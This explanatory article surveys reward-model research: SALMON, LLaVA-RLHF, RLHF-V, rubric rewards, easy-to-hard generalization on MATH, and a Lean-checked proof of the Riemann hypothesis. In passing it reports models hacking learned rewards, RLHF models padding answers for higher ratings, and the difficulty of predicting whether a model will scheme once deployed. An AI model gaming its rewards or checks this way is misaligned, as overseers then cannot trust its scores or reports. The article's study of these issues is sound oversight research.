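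The accuracy table above suggests how well AI feedback might have worked by itself. On helpfulness, the reward model scored 71.8 with human data alone and 72.1 after SALMON training, so the synthetic labels made it steerable without making it noticeably more accurate. The assistant acting as judge had learned from no preference labels and scored 68.4, so AI feedback alone might have come close on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the judge scored only 54.3, barely better than guessing, against 70.3 for the model trained on human preferences. The test pairs come from the same collection as half of the human training data, which favours that model, but a gap of sixteen points is large. Dromedary-2's reward model probably learned to judge harm mostly from human preferences.

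### Giving the reward model facts

LLaVA-RLHF, from September 2023, addresses the problem of a reward model that cannot detect its own mistakes. It builds on LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to Vicuna and answers questions about pictures. LLaVA often hallucinates, describing things that aren't in the image. This is partly because a text-only GPT-4 wrote the 150,000 conversations about images in its training data, working only from captions and lists of objects.

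The researchers first trained LLaVA further on about 122,000 existing questions, answers and captions from human annotators. Then they collected 10,000 new human preferences. For each, a crowdworker saw an image and two answers and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they didn't differ in hallucinations.

An ordinary reward model trained on these choices could easily give wrong answers high scores. It started as a copy of the assistant, so if the assistant mistook a shadow for a dog, the reward model was likely to do the same. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it facts about the image along with the answer. For most questions, these were five captions written by people, and for some multiple-choice questions, they were three written explanations of the correct answer. The assistant never sees these facts. If it describes a dog in a kitchen and the captions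 mention only a woman cooking, the reward model can use the mismatch to lower the score. The check is incomplete because five short captions leave out most of what is in a room.

Two simple rules supplement the score by taking off points for length and for picking the wrong option on a question with a known answer. In SALMON the group rewarded length on general questions, but here it penalized length because longer answers contained more hallucinations.

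On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers, and the total is expressed as a percentage of a text-only GPT-4's score. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF scored 94.1 percent, reported as 94 in the paper's abstract, and the 13-billion version scored 95.6, the figure given on the project page. A 96.6 elsewhere on that page looks like a misprint. The original LLaVA models scored 81.0 and 84.9.

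For hallucinations the group built its own test, MMHal-Bench, with 96 questions chosen because LLaVA had answered them wrongly. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image. These are the scores of the smaller model at each stage:

| | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| After training on human-annotated data | 86.3 | 1.8 |
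| After ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| After RLHF with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers but did not reduce hallucination because, according to the paper, the model learned to write longer answers. Adding facts improved the score on MMHal-Bench, but that comparison also includes the two penalties, so the length penalty may account for part of the improvement. The larger model scored 2.53, still low on a six-point scale.

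Unlike SALMON, this method adds human work, including captions and correct answers, but only the 10,000 comparisons were new.

### A rival with 1,400 labels

In *RLHF-V* (December 2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues argued that asking annotators to choose between two long answers wastes their effort, because each answer may have its own mistakes and the choice doesn't show the model which words were wrong. Their annotators instead rewrote only the hallucinated passages, usually two or three in an answer of about 64 words. The model then learned directly from each pair of original and corrected answers, without a separate reward model, and the corrected words counted five times as much as the rest.

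Yu and colleagues used 1,400 such corrections. On MMHal-Bench, human judges found hallucinations in 52.1 percent of RLHF-V's answers, 65.6 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's and 70.8 percent of the original LLaVA's. LLaVA-RLHF therefore hallucinated on only about five fewer of the 96 questions than the original LLaVA, a much smaller gain than GPT-4's grades suggest. The two measures differ, since GPT-4 gave a graded score and the judges answered yes or no. Yu and colleagues used human judges because they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the benchmark's incomplete descriptions. Sun and colleagues, however, had checked two models' answers and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 94 percent of the time.

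The contrast between 1,400 labels and 10,000 overstates RLHF-V's advantage, because correcting an answer takes more work than choosing between answers, and the two systems began from different models. RLHF-V was also trained on VQAv2, a large set of human answers to questions about images. On a wider test with human judges, that step alone cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 74.7 to 65.1 percent, half of the total drop to 55.5 percent. LLaVA 1.5, a newer LLaVA without preference training, matched RLHF-V's 52.1 on MMHal-Bench.

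Yu and colleagues provided a fairer comparison by training their model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preferences about hallucination. Training it on about 200 corrections worked as well. For this kind of error, more informative labels saved more human effort than a better-informed reward model did.

### Reward models that read rubrics

Since 2025, researchers have returned to SALMON's idea of a reward that depends on written criteria, now usually called rubrics. SALMON sampled its principles at random, though Sun and colleagues said the best ones probably depend on the question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the reward model write principles for each case and then use them to criticise the answers. This removes the need to choose principles in advance, but outsiders no longer have a short, fixed list to inspect.

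In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward combines the answer's scores on them. A maths problem with a known solution is the simplest case, with correctness as the only criterion. The same training can therefore cover both problems with checkable answers and tasks such as giving advice. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards for correct answers did better than either alone, and other work that uses rubrics to penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that rubrics have also been applied to models that work with images.

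The source of the criteria still varies. QuRL, one system in the survey, gathers them from the web for each question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) rely on subject-matter experts to guide the criteria in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

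## From 2024: training on easy problems to solve hard ones

Expert-written criteria help only where experts know what a good answer looks like. In the easy-to-hard paper, Gan and his co-authors turned to problems whose answers nobody can grade. They asked whether a model that people supervise only on easy tasks could still do well on hard ones.

They argue that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute. If the same holds for language models, a reward model trained to find mistakes in solutions to easy problems may also find them in solutions to hard ones, which contain many of the same kinds of steps. The policy model could then learn from the reward model's scores on problems that no person has solved.

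This is one of several approaches to scalable oversight. In another, people use AI tools to help them judge difficult work. A third, weak-to-strong generalization, comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They use a weak model in place of the human supervisor to label hard tasks for a stronger model, often wrongly, and measure how far the stronger model outperforms the weak one. Sun and colleagues instead assume that the labels are reliable but available only up to a certain level of difficulty. The better analogy for human supervision depends on the task. A reviewer of a very large program can give a fallible opinion, as in the weak-to-strong setting, but there may be no useful opinion on an unproved conjecture, which is closer to the setting Sun and colleagues study.

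### The experiment

The problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition questions graded from level 1 to level 5. The models could learn from solutions and correct answers for levels 1 to 3, but had only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The researchers held back 500 problems from all levels, known as MATH500, for the final test. They started from Llemma, a base model for mathematics, in versions with 7 billion (7b) and 34 billion (34b) parameters.

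Sun and colleagues trained on two sets of solutions written by language models, which they called "simulated human demonstrations", because the human-written solutions in MATH skip many steps and are hard for a model to imitate. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. ChatGPT wrote those in MetaMath, and no person marked their steps. The step labels came from Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model continues from each step many times and a program counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Training on these solutions is also a form of distillation, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT had probably learned from plenty of hard mathematics.

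The group trained three kinds of reward model on the easy problems. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model judges each line of the solution. The third kind, which they call an OPRM, learns from both sorts of label. They tested 7b versions on balanced samples, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| | Steps judged correctly | Whole solutions judged correctly |
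|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process reward model | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined model (OPRM) | 79.8% | 74.4% |

Even the combined model misjudged a quarter of the solutions, but a model with that error rate can still be useful when there are many solutions to compare.

### Choosing among many answers

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the policy model unchanged. The policy writes many solutions to a problem, and the scores help to choose among them, which is called re-ranking. Suppose it writes five solutions. Three end in the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two end in 15, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Majority voting picks 12, by three votes to two. Weighted voting adds up the scores, which gives 0.5 for 12 and 1.1 for 15, and picks 15. In symbols, the chosen answer is

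$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\;\prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that its step $j$ is correct. Because the score multiplies the steps together, one bad step ruins it. Five steps at 0.9 give a score of 0.59, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.07.

The paper gives a real example from level 5. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the question is how long a hallway is if the robot crosses it in 90 seconds. The most popular answer, with 139 votes, was 36 metres, which comes from mixing up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, had only 99 votes, but its scores added up to 23.7, against 11.3 for 36 metres.

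The 34b model, trained only on easy problems, scored 24.8 percent on MATH500 with a single answer, 46.0 percent by majority vote over 256 answers, and 52.5 percent by weighted vote over 1,024. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling and voting, which need no reward model. The reward model helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, though the paper shows this only as curves. Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. The curves support this, but hard problems also leave more room for improvement, since the most common answer to an easy problem is usually already right.

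Re-ranking also can't select a correct answer that the policy never generates. For many level 5 problems, no sample was correct, however many the researchers drew.

They repeated the test on APPS, a set of programming exercises, using Code Llama models and an outcome reward model trained only on introductory exercises. The 34b model's most probable program passed every test on 6.0 percent of interview-level questions. This rose to 10.7 percent when the reward model chose the best of 16 programs, while a perfect judge with 16 programs would have reached 18.3 percent. On the 100 competition-level questions, the number solved rose from one to three.

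### Reinforcement learning on the hard questions

Re-ranking a thousand solutions takes a lot of compute, so the group also used the reward model to train the policy. On easy questions, they rewarded the policy for a correct final answer and for steps the reward model scored highly. On hard questions, they used only the reward model's scores.

The 7b model trained this way on MetaMath data scored 34.0 percent with a single answer per problem. The best earlier model, which had learned from problems of all levels, scored 33.0 percent. This is the result behind the claim that easy supervision can outperform full supervision, but it looks much weaker when easy and hard problems are counted separately. The averages in the paper imply that MATH500 has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. All of these models began with supervised fine-tuning on easy problems:

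| Further training | Easy | Hard | All | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% | 39 |
| PPO on easy questions, final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% | 40 |
| PPO on all questions, final answers for all | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% | 35 |
| PPO on all questions, reward model for the hard ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 42 |
| DPO on easy questions, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 42 |
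| DPO on all questions, with reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% | 28 |

With reinforcement learning, the model solved 23 more easy problems and three more hard ones. Chance could easily move a score on 262 problems by six, so the gain on hard problems may not be real. On PRM800K data, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39, which is still a small gain.

The last two rows of the table also fit the paper's argument poorly. DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse solutions, matched the best result without training on any hard questions. When the researchers added hard questions, with only the reward model to score solutions, the model solved 11 fewer of the hard test problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The paper's central idea was to use an evaluator to learn from unsolved problems, which here helped slightly with one algorithm and hurt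 results with the other.

Correct answers to hard problems didn't help either. The PPO model that had them solved only 35 hard test problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the 7b model solved 36 when trained on all levels, 39 when trained only on easy problems and 40 when trained only on hard ones. Easy supervision kept up with full supervision partly because this small model gained little from hard examples. A better test would use a model that clearly benefits from hard labels and measure how much of that benefit it keeps without them.

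Sun and colleagues also used a little supervision on hard problems to choose when to stop training. They kept the version of each model that did best on 500 validation problems with known answers, drawn from all five difficulty levels. They could not have done this with a class of problems that nobody had solved.

### Later tests of easy-to-hard generalization

In early 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that a model trained directly on easy questions could do nearly as well on hard ones as a model trained on hard questions. Many of their tests were multiple-choice, where the model only has to recognise the right option. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted problems into finer bands of difficulty and found that training on easier bands did not consistently help on harder ones, or vice versa. This weakens the hope that easy data alone will be enough, but it doesn't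 contradict the claim that evaluators generalize better, because the training was done on the model that writes the answers.

*ProcessBench*, a 2024 test by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how well evaluators find the first wrong step in a worked solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, many to olympiad-level problems. Existing process reward models generally did not generalise to problems harder than those in the MATH collection. General language models did better than these reward models when simply asked to criticise the solution step by step. Finding the exact error is a stricter task than re-ranking, in which a judge only has to be right on average. Still, a reward model that gets worse as problems get harder is a poor guide for training on the hardest ones.

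DeepSeek gave up on process rewards for its R1 reasoning model in 2025. According to its report, single steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels are unreliable and human ones don't scale. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the whole process. DeepSeek did find such models useful for re-ranking, in line with the stronger half of the easy-to-hard results. For training in mathematics, it used a simple program that compared the final answer with the known one.

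With this kind of reward, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because every attempt earns zero. Two papers try to get around this. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row and rewrote them in easier formats. Training on the rewritten problems improved performance on the originals. *POPE* (2026) started from problems that a model had failed 128 times and gave it guidance during training. Performance kept improving with guidance, whereas mixing in ordinary easy problems made the model worse on the hard set than training on hard problems alone. Both methods still rely on having the correct answer to each hard problem.

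The mix of problems also matters in distillation, where a stronger model guides a student model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It considers using AI for alignment research, where nobody can reliably grade much of the output. A developer could train a model to predict the results of experiments, which are easy to check, and hope that it also learns to predict whether an AI system will scheme once deployed. But to find out whether the skill transfers, someone has to evaluate the model on the hard task, and the developer chose the easier task because the hard one is difficult to evaluate. Sun and colleagues could measure transfer only because MATH has an answer key for levels 4 and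 5.

### The Riemann hypothesis and proof checkers

The easy-to-hard paper named the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, as examples of hard tasks without known answers. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude.

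In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

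Few people could have judged the argument by reading it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's blog *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that one checker took just under 28 minutes and another little more than three.

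This is an extreme case of checking being easier than producing, but the judge was a proof checker rather than a learned model, which could have made mistakes on such unfamiliar material. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. A proof checker applies those rules the same way to school arithmetic and to the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't have to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. Its result also doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument persuasive.

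People still have to check that the code proves the right theorem. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), warns that AI-written code needs such tests because models may hack their rewards, and Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. The same post, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, discusses 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have been misled.

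Most tasks have nothing like a proof checker. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but only those that someone thought to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. No one knows how to state as a theorem that an experiment would reveal dishonesty, that medical advice is sound, or that a policy is wise. For such work, developers still need human or learned judges, and how well learned judges handle harder cases remains an open question.

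### Gan's later work on reasoning

Gan's later work on reasoning moved closer to rewards that a program can check. He is the last author of *Satori* (2025), which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to pause during a solution and decide whether to continue, re-examine its work or try another approach. The model first learns the format from a small set of synthetic examples. It then trains with reinforcement learning, sometimes restarting partway through earlier attempts, including ones that went wrong.

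Most of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one, so every training problem needs a known answer, whatever its difficulty. The model also earns a bonus for correcting a mistaken attempt, and a learned evaluator, the outcome reward model, adds a finer-grained score.

*Satori-SWE*, from later in 2025 and also with Gan as last author, applies reinforcement learning to software repair. The model revises its own patches over several rounds, and training rewards it for patches that score higher than the ones it started from. After training, it can improve its patches without a separate reward model to choose among them.
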